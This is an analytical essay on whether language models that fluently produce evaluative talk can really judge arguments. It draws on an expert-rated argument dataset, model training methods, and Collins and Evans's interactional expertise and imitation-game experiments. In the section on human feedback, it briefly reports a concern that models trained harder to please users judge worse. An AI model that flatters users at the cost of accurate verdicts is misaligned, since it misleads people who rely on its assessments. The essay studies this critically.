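# Can fluency in evaluative discourse amount to real evaluative competence?

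## What does the claim say, and what counts as judging an argument?

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text largely from text that people have written. Much of that text is evaluative discourse, which is what people say and write when they assess something, such as reviews, exam marks, objections and verdicts with reasons. Current models produce evaluative discourse fluently, meaning that competent speakers accept the result as normal. It is less clear whether they have evaluative competence, the ability to reach sound verdicts on new cases because of the merits of those cases. Some sociologists, philosophers and computer scientists think the models lack it. In their view, a system that learned from evaluative discourse can only reproduce that discourse.

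A small example shows how the two abilities can come apart. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected texts that defend some position, added critiques (short arguments against the position), and rated the critiques by hand. One of the texts concerns the gap between "is" and "ought", the thesis, usually credited to David Hume, that purely factual statements never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The text offers a supposed counterexample:

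1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premise 1 concerns a person's state of mind and premise 2 concerns the truth of her beliefs, and both look like matters of fact. One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought", so the argument doesn't derive an "ought" from facts alone.

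That objection fails because the word "ought" appears in premise 1 only inside a report of what somebody thinks. Someone who denies that anybody has ever had a moral obligation can accept premise 1, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. But they can't accept premise 2, which calls all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs true. Some of those beliefs are about what people ought to do, so accepting premise 2 means accepting the norm that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Another critique of the same text makes this point against premise 2, and three experts gave it overall scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They gave the critique of premise 1 scores of 0.00, 0.00 and 0.05.

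Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from the company Anthropic, gave the failed critique 0.9. The full ratings show where it parted from the experts:

| Score | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality (how much the position depends on what the critique attacks) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength (how far the critique refutes what it attacks) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness (how much of the critique is true) | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
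| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Dead weight (how much of it is beside the point) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Single issue (whether it sticks to one objection) | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The model matched the experts on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, which a reader can score without working out whether the objection succeeds. It did not match them on strength, correctness or the overall score, which do depend on that. Its explanation still reads well. It restates both texts accurately and includes the remark that premise 1 "describes a belief", which is why the critique fails. But two sentences later it includes the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", and by the end it describes the critique as "focused, devastating".

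Cooper and colleagues present this as one of the model's largest errors on their collection, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen. But they call this kind of failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning, fairly typical. They also found that showing a model some worked examples beforehand prevents some of these failures.

### The claim in three premises

People who deny that models can judge seldom set the argument out in steps. It comes to roughly this:

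1. Language models learn to evaluate from human evaluative discourse.
2. Learning from the discourse yields only the ability to produce more of it.
3. Judging takes more than the ability to produce the discourse.

The argument concludes that language models cannot judge. This follows only if premise 1 means that models learn to evaluate from talk alone. Premise 2 would not apply to a model that also learned from checks on whether its answers were right.

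The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, and the computer scientist Simon Thorne hold a version of all three. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026), they write that models "depend, at base, on statistical relationships in the corpus of written discourse". They conclude that a model can tell a fringe idea from a promising one only by mimicking verdicts that people have already written down. Scientists instead use tacit knowledge, which they have not put or cannot put into words and which they pick up mostly through conversation in small groups. Collins and Thorne take no position on whether models understand anything, and they accept that changes in training can improve performance.

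Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) are less cautious. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that models learn only "how language behaves", and that more data refines this without turning it into anything else. They call a human judgment a "world-directed, value-infused commitment" and a model's judgment "merely a linguistic prediction", even when it is accurate. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) agrees that plausible text should not be mistaken for evaluated text, but rejects the comparison between human and machine on which they base their argument.

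The simplest reason for premise 2 comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by reward, explained below). In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he said that language models are "about mimicking people" and that their training contains no ground truth, so there is no right thing for them to say. A continuation can match what a person would have written and still be false, and text prediction scores it the same either way. Patel objected that nothing could predict so much text without some model of the world the text is about. Sutton answered that people have such a model, but mimicking them is not the same as having one. This exchange is close to the centre of the dispute. It also shows why premise 2 is less obvious than it looks, since people learn from talk too. Collins and the sociologist Robert Evans use the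 term interactional expertise for mastering a specialist field's language through immersion in its talk, without being able to do its work.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what judging means. In his 2019 talk *Reckoning and Judgment*, the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning, the calculation at which computers excel, from judgment, which is deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". By that standard, premise 3 is true almost by definition. A model that rated every critique as the experts did would still not judge, because nothing would be at stake for it, and no study of its ratings could change that. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, calls this conception "highly idealized". Pamuk argues that it may be a suitable standard for intelligence but gives less guidance than Smith supposes on when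 people should use AI. Evaluative competence is a more modest standard, which requires sound verdicts reached because of the merits of what is judged and leaves open whether the judge must also care. Someone deciding whether to rely on a verdict mostly needs to know whether the judge is competent in this sense, and evidence about that can count for or against premise 3.

### How models learn

Premise 1 is a claim about training. Developers train models in three main ways, typically beginning with text prediction and adding the others afterwards.

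In text prediction, or pre-training, the developer trains the model on billions or trillions of examples of writing, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal settings to make the one that did come next more probable. Suppose the passage is a referee report that has reached the words "the argument in section 3 fails because". The model gets credit for matching whatever the referee wrote next, whether or not the referee was right. Premise 1 is therefore true of this stage.

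Reinforcement learning from human feedback starts with people saying which of a model's outputs they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, which Verma (2026) calls a "learned judge" in *What Broke & Why*, to predict these preferences. They then adjust the main model towards outputs that this judge scores highly. This training adds a verdict on the model's talk, but the standard is still human approval. If the raters like the sound of "premise 1 already contains an ought", the training will reinforce the mistake about Aunt Dahlia. Cooper and colleagues also worry that a more capable model can have worse judgement if its developer trained it harder to please users.

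Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human rater with a program. The program compares the model's answer to a known solution or runs tests on code the model wrote, and training makes successful outputs more likely. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this removes the need for human feedback. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Quantum Reasoning* (2026) reports that DeepSeek used two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for the required format. DeepSeek did not score the reasoning before the answer, but the model still began to produce passages of self-checking and reflection there.

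Those passages are a kind of evaluative discourse, and the training reinforced them because they led to correct answers, whether or not any reader would have liked them. So premise 1, taken strictly, is false of models trained this way. This exception is important because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from training done after text prediction and from extra computation when the model is used. Sutton granted that mathematics is different, because a model can have the goal of finding a proof there.

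A defender of the claim still has two replies. First, the training began from a model that had already learned from human writing, so the reward may have selected among ways of checking that people had already written down. Second, the rewards mainly cover mathematics and code. No program can check an answer to the puzzle about Aunt Dahlia, and we would have to measure whether habits of checking that work in algebra also work on such a puzzle.

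Developers have also extended reward to questions of that kind. They write a rubric, a list of explicit criteria, and have a model judge (a language model that rates, ranks or marks someone's work) score each output against it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) surveys this practice. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that the method depends heavily on the quality of the scorer. If a model judge only echoes human talk, a model trained on its scores would learn to do the same.

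### Four tests

"Can it judge?" runs together several questions that need different evidence. Four tests keep them apart:

1. Sounding like an evaluator: competent speakers accept the reviews, objections and reasons as normal.
2. Agreeing with experts: the verdicts match those of people who know the subject.
3. Responding to merits and not to surface: the verdict changes when the quality of the work changes, and stays put when only its presentation does.
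4. Being right where the truth can be checked: the verdict matches an answer key, meaning an accepted way of settling which answer is correct, such as a proof check or an experiment.

In the Aunt Dahlia case, Opus 4's explanation sounds like an evaluator's but contradicts all three experts. This one case shows that passing the first test does not imply passing the second.

A judge can agree with experts for the wrong reasons. In the collection that Cooper and colleagues built, critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, while long critiques that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. A judge that sorted by length and style would agree with the experts fairly often without weighing a single argument, and the researchers warn that a model could do well in such "meaningless ways". Length, style and order of presentation are surface cues, features that can sway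 a verdict without bearing on merit. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) tested the effect of order by having model judges compare pairs of arguments in both orders. When the judges chose the same argument both times, it was usually the one that human raters preferred. Order affected the larger judge more when the raters found the arguments nearly equal. It reversed its choice on 16.6% of those pairs, compared with 2.6% of the pairs where the human preference was strongest.

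The value of agreeing with experts also depends on how much the experts agree with each other. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read 180 pairs of legal arguments and picked the argument in each pair that they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, when chance alone would produce agreement on about 90. A model that matched one graduate perfectly would therefore have matched the other hardly better than chance. The near-unanimous zeros for the Aunt Dahlia critique are a much firmer standard.

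Someone who attends to an argument's merits can still reach the wrong verdict. An examiner may judge a long proof only on its content, ignoring the handwriting and the author's reputation, and still miss a division by zero. Passing a later test also does not require passing the earlier ones. A proof-checking program passes the fourth within its narrow domain but fails the first completely, because it accepts or rejects a proof without producing anything a person would take for a review.

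The fourth test is not available for many questions, including some on which alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, would most like help. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls a question conceptual if it has no realistically accessible true answer and no accepted method for settling it, but people can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. According to the paper, a core hope for managing the risks of AI is that AI systems will help people understand their situation, plan ahead and develop countermeasures, and much of that work rests on argument, without practical feedback from experiments. If models only reproduce the talk, they will give assessments like Opus 4's on subjects where researchers have little besides further argument to help them catch the mistakes. If models can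 weigh arguments, they could take over part of the work. In August 2026 the best model on the index, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Agreement with expert ratings of arguments makes up 60% of that score, and the rest comes from tests of logical consistency and of reasoning about decisions.

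## Can someone learn to understand a field by talking with its members?

According to premise 2, learning from evaluative discourse yields only the ability to produce more of it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) defend nearly the opposite view about people: someone who talks long enough with a field's practitioners can come to understand the field well enough to judge its technical questions, without ever doing its work. Their theory of interactional expertise grew out of a dispute over whether a computer needs a body to be intelligent.

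### Madeleine and the talking lion

From the 1960s onwards, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers would never have human-like intelligence without bodies that let them move around and experience the world. *What Computers Still Can't Do* (Dreyfus 1992) discusses the sentences "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers take "it" to be the dog. If the second sentence were "She pressed her nose up against it", they would take "it" to be the window. Dreyfus thought people work this out by imagining what they would feel and do in Mary's place, and by drawing on their practical sense of how to get closer to something behind a barrier. He doubted that any collection of facts about dogs and windows could replace these abilities.

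The sentences came from Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher who was trying to write down common sense as an enormous database of facts and rules. His counterexample to Dreyfus was Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks had described. She had been blind from birth, used a wheelchair and could not read braille with her hands, but she spoke fluently and had ordinary common sense. Lenat argued that if she had learned all this through language, a learner doesn't need a normal human body.

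Dreyfus answered that Madeleine was nothing like a computer. She had feelings and social skills, and other people could move her body around, all of which could help her imagine things she could not do herself. Her case therefore left open the possibility that people need bodily skills and imagination even to learn common sense from books.

Collins thought the dispute confused a question about communities with one about individuals. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, he discussed Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Lions' knees don't bend as ours do, so a society of talking lions would not have our concept of a chair. But Collins argued that a lion cub with the capacity for conversation, if raised among people, would learn to recognise chairs as it learned to speak, even though it could never sit on one comfortably. He thought a wild talking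 lion would baffle us because most of its friends had lions' bodies and interests, not because of the shape of its own legs.

A community's language depends on its members' bodies and activities, but an individual can learn the language without sharing either. The language of tennis could not exist if nobody played tennis, but someone who has never held a racket can learn it from people who play. Collins and Evans call this the separation principle. Collins (2016) acknowledges in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that it departs from the philosophy he started from, in which people's concepts and actions are two aspects of the same thing.

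Madeleine is weak evidence for the principle. Collins and Evans concede that Sacks wrote about her for a different purpose and is not a reliable source on this point. Collins also attributes her fluency to conversation, while Dreyfus reports that she acquired common sense from books that people read to her. That difference matters for a machine that learns from text. Collins never took her case to show that computers could be intelligent. He agreed with Lenat about bodies but held that computers would still fail because nobody can socialise them into a community.

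### What Collins learned from the physicists

The term "interactional expertise" came from Collins's fieldwork among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves. He did eight interviews in Britain and America in 1972 for his doctorate, and 14 more in 1975 and 1976. Collins (2017) recounts in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* that between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with any other group, including his fellow sociologists. He went to nearly all their conferences and workshops and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner. He could not do a calculation, help to build the apparatus or contribute to a paper, but he came to believe that he could make reasonable technical judgements.

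An argument from 2000, which Collins and Evans reproduce in part, illustrates what he meant. Barry Barish was the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors with four-kilometre arms. Collins told him that the project needed more basic research on noise, the unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal, before anyone could build the detectors with confidence. Barish's answer seemed decisive. A 40-metre prototype had already reduced the noise to about the level LIGO needed, and making the arms a hundred times longer would provide the rest of the sensitivity.

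In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops here and invites readers to work out what he should say next. Anyone who had followed his explanation of the science should have understood Barish's point. He wrote that a reader who couldn't continue the argument had less interactional expertise than he did, despite feeling that they knew as much.

He then asked whether the prototype had been using power recycling, which LIGO would need to get more light into its longer arms. It had not. Barish agreed that some noise could depend on the configuration, so the prototype's results might not reveal all the noise that the big detectors would face. But he said such noise was merely "technical", meaning that it would be hard work to remove but posed no fundamental obstacle.

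Collins had found an assumption in an argument and asked a question that exposed it, which is the kind of thing evaluative competence requires. But he was building on the objections of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist, and he knew that a previous director had reported new noise whenever the configuration changed. The exchange also doesn't establish that Collins was right, and Barish kept to his view. Collins himself wrote that nothing depended on what he thought, because Barish was the one who had to act on the judgment and take responsibility for it. By Smith's standard, which ties judgment to responsible action, Collins's side of the argument might not count as judgment, however competent it was. Later, he tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself and got into another heated disagreement with the physicists. He and Evans describe that attempt as futile and perhaps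 misguided.

### Bluffing, reading and doing

*Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins, 2004) places this ability between formal knowledge, which people can state in propositions, and embodied skill. Collins describes interactional expertise as "walking the talk" because it allows a person to make sound technical judgements, unlike bluffing, with which it is easily confused. Collins could not have relied on stock phrases with Barish, because he had to respond to an argument as it developed.

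Collins and Evans say that people can't get interactional expertise by reading alone, either. Someone with a general education who perseveres with the professional journals gains what they call primary source knowledge, but can't tell which papers the field takes seriously. In 1996 Joseph Weber, a physicist who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking those detections to bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked physicists about the paper and found that only he had read it. To an outsider it looked as though it might deserve a Nobel prize, but Weber's credibility had fallen so low that specialists ignored it. Collins and his colleague Martin Weinel use the term domain-specific discrimination for specialists' knowledge of whom and what to take seriously in their field.

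This example reflects less well on the specialists than Collins suggests. An author's record is evidence about a new claim but not part of the argument for it, and people who haven't read a paper haven't weighed its merits. Their decision may have been a sensible use of their time and still tell us little about their ability to judge arguments.

Collins and Evans explain the gap between reading and conversation by tacit knowledge. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte (2015), in *Bringing tacit knowledge back to contributory and interactional expertise*, set out three kinds that Collins distinguishes:

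- Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could make explicit but, for some practical or accidental reason, haven't. The unobvious step in a textbook problem is an example.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is a skill of the body, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and a person acquires it by immersion in the group. It includes a sense of which problems matter and which papers are out of date.

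A determined student could pick up much of the relational and somatic kinds of tacit knowledge alone, but conversation is supposed to supply the collective kind. The group's knowledge keeps changing, so interactional expertise fades when contact stops, as Collins found after he began attending fewer meetings.

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. Collins and Evans think that everyone who has it also has interactional expertise, since a novice needs the language to learn the craft. They also think an outsider who has only the language is closer to the insiders than we might suppose, because each insider has only one of the field's many specialities. In gravitational-wave physics, for example, a person who designs mirror suspensions has to coordinate with people who analyse data, and knows their work mainly from talking to them.

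Collins and Evans find the same ability at work in peer review and project management. A referee has rarely done exactly the work under review. The manager of a large project must choose between technologies in a way the scientists will respect, but generally doesn't make day-to-day technical contributions. Collins also sat in on committee meetings, some at the US National Science Foundation, and saw no one calculate or experiment. The members talked, and at most reported the results of calculations and experiments.

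The reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* was not persuaded. Collins and Evans had played down mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to the job. The reviewer would rather have a paper refereed by a physicist from another field than by a sociologist who could talk like a specialist. In the reviewer's view, experience of doing physics counts for more than a qualitative grasp of what the specialists find important.

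Referees and managers are poor evidence that talk is enough, because most of them have practised some science themselves. Collins and Evans call expertise carried over from another field "referred expertise". They say it is unclear whether managers rely on this or on interactional expertise alone, and that it doesn't matter very much. It matters a great deal for premise 2, because only someone who learned through talk, without having practised a neighbouring field, is a counterexample.

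### How far the hypothesis goes

Collins and Evans also propose a bolder version, the strong interactional hypothesis, under which a person with interactional expertise alone could in principle become so fluent that no test involving only language would distinguish them from a contributory expert. Collins gives the example of someone blind and in a wheelchair from birth who, by talking with tennis players at length, could come to understand tennis as well as someone who had played all their life.

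The hypothesis about language also has consequences for judgement. People usually give technical verdicts, and their reasons for them, in words, so a well-designed language test should reveal whether an interactional expert's verdicts are noticeably worse than a practitioner's. Collins and Evans accept this consequence, writing that understanding gained through language can equal that of practitioners "when it comes to making technical judgements".

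Collins and Evans present the hypothesis as a bold conjecture in Karl Popper's sense, a claim worth making because it invites attempts to refute it. It is hard to test, because someone who fails may simply not have had enough immersion, and someone who passes may have learned partly from something other than language. They did not really believe the hypothesis when they began testing whether blind people could pass as sighted, and were surprised not to find the point at which it failed. They have since accepted that it may hold only for people whose limitations began somewhat after birth, because some conditions present from birth affect early brain development.

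### Does talk do the work by itself?

In the four-part exchange *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins 2007), the philosopher Evan Selinger argues that Collins underestimates the body's importance for learning a first language. He challenges Collins to explain how an entity without a body could become fluent in any language. Collins grants that he has shown less about the irrelevance of the body than he thought, but says that Selinger's argument requires only a vestige of a normal body. He would rather investigate whether and how the ability to become socialised declines as the body becomes more limited. Dreyfus thinks both have a point but maintains that full understanding requires bodily engagement.

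Collins's concession does little to weaken his theory as applied to people, because everyone he studies has a body. It is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to apply the theory to machines, because a text-trained model lacks even a vestigial body. But the embodiment argument may not rule out all machines. Selinger (2008), in *Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence*, maintains that Dreyfus never meant the argument as a criticism of all possible forms of AI.

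Rodrigo Ribeiro, a former doctoral student of Collins and Evans, and his co-author Lima raised a more practical difficulty. Collins had talked to physicists, but he had also visited their laboratories and stood beside their equipment. Ribeiro and Lima distinguished learning from talk alone, learning from talk while physically close to the practice, and learning by taking part, and argued that a person's understanding depends on which of these they have done. They wrote that there was not a single example of interactional expertise acquired purely through talk.

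Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that being near a practice may be an efficient way to learn its language, but not a necessary one. They also question what Collins could have learned by looking. A visitor to a detector sees concrete covers, steel tubes and screens full of displays, most of which Collins didn't understand. The visits helped because they brought him close to the people he needed to talk to.

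Collins did learn some physics on one visit. In Tokyo, physicists were puzzled by noise in a detector called TAMA, and many outsiders blamed light scattering off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host said this was wrong, because shaking the tube had no effect on the output. Collins later told this to Gary Sanders, the project manager of LIGO, and convinced him that scattered light was not the cause. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, and Sanders certainly had not. A description of the experiment was enough to convince Sanders, who already knew a great deal about detectors, but the story doesn't show how a listener without that background would have judged it.

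Collins and Evans's main evidence that physical closeness isn't necessary comes from their experiments with blind people, who cannot have watched the things they describe. They admit that these experiments are close to a proper test but imperfect, because the participants lost their sight in early childhood rather than being born blind. Ribeiro and Lima are therefore right that the strong hypothesis remains unproved. But even if Collins needed to stand beside the detectors and watch others work, he still learned to discuss and assess physics that he could not do himself.

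### Is the category well drawn?

Mads Goddiksen doubted that immersion is always necessary. Goddiksen argued that people can gain some expertise from classes and exercises, and saw no reason in principle why they could not get a basic form of interactional expertise from publications alone. Goddiksen also distinguished speaking a field's language from "imitational expertise", the ability to answer questions as an expert would. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte accepted that reading can give someone a limited ability to follow experts' talk. They argued that it cannot give more, because interactional expertise includes immersion by definition and collective tacit knowledge, by its nature, can only be acquired through immersion.

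Put that way, the reply is true by definition. If collective tacit knowledge is whatever people can learn only through immersion, then readers lack it, but we still don't know which judgements they will get wrong. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte also make a testable claim, that people who have only read the literature are much more likely to misjudge which papers are relevant and which are outdated.

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, object that Collins and Evans define interactional expertise too narrowly by treating success in an imitation game as the mark of it. In this game, a judge compares written answers from a member of a group and from someone pretending to be one. Plaisance and Kennedy's main example is a group of AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research and challenged the rules for testing drugs. Researchers assumed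 that they had to show a drug was safe before doctors could prescribe it. The activists pointed out that for patients with a fatal disease and no other treatment, a drug with serious side effects might do less harm than no drug. Their intervention led to substantial changes in testing. They might well have failed an imitation game, because they did not talk like researchers and openly criticised the medical establishment. Plaisance and Kennedy would instead ask whether a person can interact "interestingly" and productively with the experts.

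Collins and Evans answer that they never required anyone to pass the game. They worry that the looser standard would let in too many people. Some parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism, for example, had engaged deeply with the question and held strong views, but without contact with the specialists they could not tell a credible paper from a cranky one. The philosophers Evan Selinger and John Mix had raised a similar concern in *On interactional expertise* (2004), complaining that Collins's own account put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level. Collins and Evans now suggest asking how long a person has spent in conversation with the specialists, and whether they can recognise credible publications without being told which they are.

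Much of this disagreement is about who should have a say in public decisions about science, but the activists' case also shows that a test of sounding like an expert could miss people who judge well. Their objection was good whether or not they sounded like medical researchers. It is less clear how much interactional expertise helped them. Collins and Evans note that Steven Epstein, the sociologist who studied the activists, thinks it contributed less to the activists' success than they have claimed.

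### What this means for premise 2

If Collins and Evans are right, premise 2 is false as a general claim about learning from talk. Collins learned the physicists' discourse without learning to do their work, and he could then find a weak point in an argument that Barish put to him on the spot. The evidence for the strong hypothesis is incomplete, but premise 2 is doubtful even if the hypothesis is somewhat too strong. Someone who judged on the merits, though less well than a practitioner, would still have gained more than the ability to talk like one.

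Someone who accepts all this can still defend a narrower premise. They could restrict it to written discourse, arguing that a model trained on text is more like the solitary reader of journals than like Collins at dinner with the physicists. They would then need to show that sound judgement requires something that conversation conveys and no amount of written text does. Or they could restrict the premise to learners that nobody can socialise, which is how Collins regarded computers in the 1990s. They would then have to explain what socialisation adds to exposure to language, and why a machine could not get it.

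The learners also differ in what they start with. Collins was an adult with a doctorate when his immersion began. He could already follow an argument, notice an unstated assumption and tell when someone was dodging a question, and the physicists' talk gave him a new subject to apply those abilities to. His case supports the view that talk can extend judgement to a new field, but it doesn't show whether a learner could acquire judgement in the first place from language alone.

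## Can experts tell an immersed outsider from a colleague?

So far, the evidence that Collins understood gravitational-wave physics comes mostly from Collins himself. He and Evans chose the imitation game as a check that did not depend on an outsider's own impression. Collins had run such games since the late 1980s, and had once tried and failed to show that women are better than men at spotting men who pretend to be women. He and Evans recall that in 2004 they began using the game to test for interactional expertise.

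### How the game works

A simple game has three players, who sit apart and communicate in writing. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, describe what each of them does:

1. The judge belongs to the group that interests the researchers, and makes up the questions.
2. The genuine member belongs to the same group and answers as themselves, without trying to sound typical.
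3. The pretender comes from a different group and answers as if they belonged to the judge's.

The researchers advise judges to ask for reasons or explanations, because a one-word answer reveals little. Judges typically ask six to eight questions and see both players' answers to each. They then guess which player is the genuine member, give their reasons, and rate their confidence on a four-point scale from having little or no idea to being pretty sure.

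The game is based on the party game that inspired Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence. In today's Turing tests, a machine pretends to be human and the judge tries to tell it from a person. Collins points out that Turing originally proposed comparing a computer pretending to be a woman with a man pretending to be a woman, so both would have to imitate a life they had not lived. Collins and Evans kept that feature but put people in all three roles and chose judges from the group being imitated.

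A pretender without expertise can still pass if the judge asks poor questions or the group is so varied that almost any answer sounds right. Evans and colleagues expected men and women to pass as each other fairly often, partly because there are so many ways to be a man or a woman. The researchers therefore compare two kinds of game. In one, the pretenders have spent years in conversation with the judge's group, and the theory predicts that judges will do no better than chance. In the other, the pretenders have had little contact with the group, and judges should be able to identify them. If judges succeed only in the second kind, we at least know that the method can detect pretenders who have had little contact with the group.

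To summarise many games, the researchers use the identification ratio:

identification ratio = (confident right guesses − confident wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses

A guess counts as confident if the judge chose one of the top two confidence levels. All other guesses count as "don't know", so they add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator. Subtracting the wrong guesses corrects for luck, since judges who guessed confidently without any real clue would be wrong about as often as right and score close to 0. The ratio is 1 if every judge confidently picked the genuine member, and negative if more judges were confidently wrong than confidently right.

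### Colours, musical notes and sight

Collins, Evans, Ribeiro and Hall published the first experiments in 2006. They tested colour-blind people and people without perfect pitch (the ability to name a musical note on hearing it). According to the summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*, judges could not distinguish colour-blind pretenders from people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch could not pass as having it.

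Both sets of pretenders lacked a perceptual ability that the judges had, which makes the comparison better than if only one group had lacked it. The researchers attribute the difference between the groups to conversation, because colour-blind people hear others talk about colour all their lives, while most people rarely meet anyone with perfect pitch. However, most colour-blind people can see some colours, so they may not have learned everything they said about colour from talk.

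Blind people are a harder case for the theory. They spend their lives talking to sighted people, while most sighted people seldom talk to the blind. The researchers had blind players pretend to be sighted while sighted judges questioned them, and sighted players pretend to be blind while blind judges questioned them. The blind players did much better, by 86% to 13% according to Collins, though he says these early experiments had few participants.

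Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, expected to find the same pattern with a different design. They asked eight blind and eight sighted people to think aloud while imagining crossing a road at a junction with traffic lights. Seven of the blind participants had been blind from birth and the eighth from the age of three, although all could perceive at least some light. The sighted participants had said they did not often spend time with blind people. Each person described the crossing once as themselves and once as a member of the other group, which made 32 descriptions.

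One blind participant, speaking as themselves, described listening to the traffic on the way to the junction and walking faster or slower to arrive with as much time as possible to cross. They wanted cars in the nearest lane to be going straight on, because those cars would shield them from others turning left. When pretending to be sighted, they described watching the walk sign and making eye contact with a driver turning right.

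A separate set of 221 judges considered the descriptions one at a time and said whether each was genuine. The judges were blind people, sighted people without frequent contact with the blind, and sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around.

The researchers measured the judges' performance with d′ ("d-prime"). In its simplest form, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of genuine and pretended descriptions, respectively, that a judge accepts as genuine, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A judge who cannot tell the two apart, including one who calls everything genuine, has a d′ of 0. The percentages below show how often a judge who favours neither answer would be right at each value of d′.

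| Judges | Telling blind people from sighted pretenders | Telling sighted people from blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| 46 blind people | 0.937 (68%) | 0.244 (55%) |
| 39 sighted mobility specialists | 0.678 (63%) | 0.398 (58%) |
| 136 other sighted people | 0.441 (59%) | 0.668 (63%) |

Blind judges could pick out the sighted pretenders, as the theory predicts, but sighted judges could also pick out the blind pretenders, which it does not predict. The only judges who could not reliably detect blind pretenders were blind themselves, and they were not experts on seeing. Arsal and colleagues think the body may matter more than Collins allows. Sighted people can close their eyes and get some idea of blindness, but someone blind from birth has no such way to learn about sight.

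Sighted judges found blind pretenders somewhat harder to detect (0.668) than blind judges found sighted pretenders (0.937). The earlier result went in the same direction, but here the margins of error overlap and the gap is much smaller than 86% to 13%. Arsal and colleagues' judges could not choose their own questions or follow up an answer. The researchers expect that restriction to make pretenders harder to catch, so it can't explain why these blind pretenders did worse than the earlier ones. Possible explanations are that the blind players in the earlier games had been able to see in early childhood, or that the earlier experiments were too small to give a reliable figure.

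The lengths of the descriptions suggest another problem with comparing sighted people's imitations to blind people's. Blind people's genuine accounts averaged 338 words and sighted people's imitations of them only 184, so a judge could have done fairly well by treating long accounts as genuine. Length can't be the whole explanation, because blind judges did better than sighted ones on the same texts. But the difference also suggests that crossing a road without sight involves many details that a pretender can leave out. Sighted people's genuine accounts averaged 85 words, and blind people's imitations of them 77. It may be easier to pass as sighted than as blind, however much the two groups have talked to each other.

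### Collins among the physicists

Collins took the test himself in 2005. A gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, which Collins and a second physicist from the field answered by email. A go-between forwarded the messages so that nobody could identify a player from an address. Nine more gravitational-wave physicists then read the answers, knowing that one of the two players was Collins, and had to say which. Seven said they could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

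The result became well known through a news story in *Nature* headed "Sociologist fools physics judges". Collins objects to any suggestion that it was a hoax, because he was trying to show that he understood the subject. Collins had only one opponent, although the review in *Physics World* describes a sociologist hidden among several physicists.

Of the nine judges, two guessed wrong and none guessed right. If we count both wrong guesses as confident, the identification ratio is (0 − 2) ÷ 9, or about −0.22. Two people guessing by coin toss would both be wrong a quarter of the time, so the negative ratio is not good evidence that Collins sounded more like a physicist than the physicist did.

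None of the nine judges identified Collins, but nine is a small sample. If a quarter of all gravitational-wave physicists could have spotted him from these answers, nine judges chosen at random would still include none of those physicists about 7.5% of the time. All nine also read the same seven pairs of answers, so the result depends on one sociologist, one physicist and one set of questions. If that physicist answered carelessly, Collins would have found it easier to pass. A later game, in which Collins also marked other people's answers, included more players and some useful comparisons.

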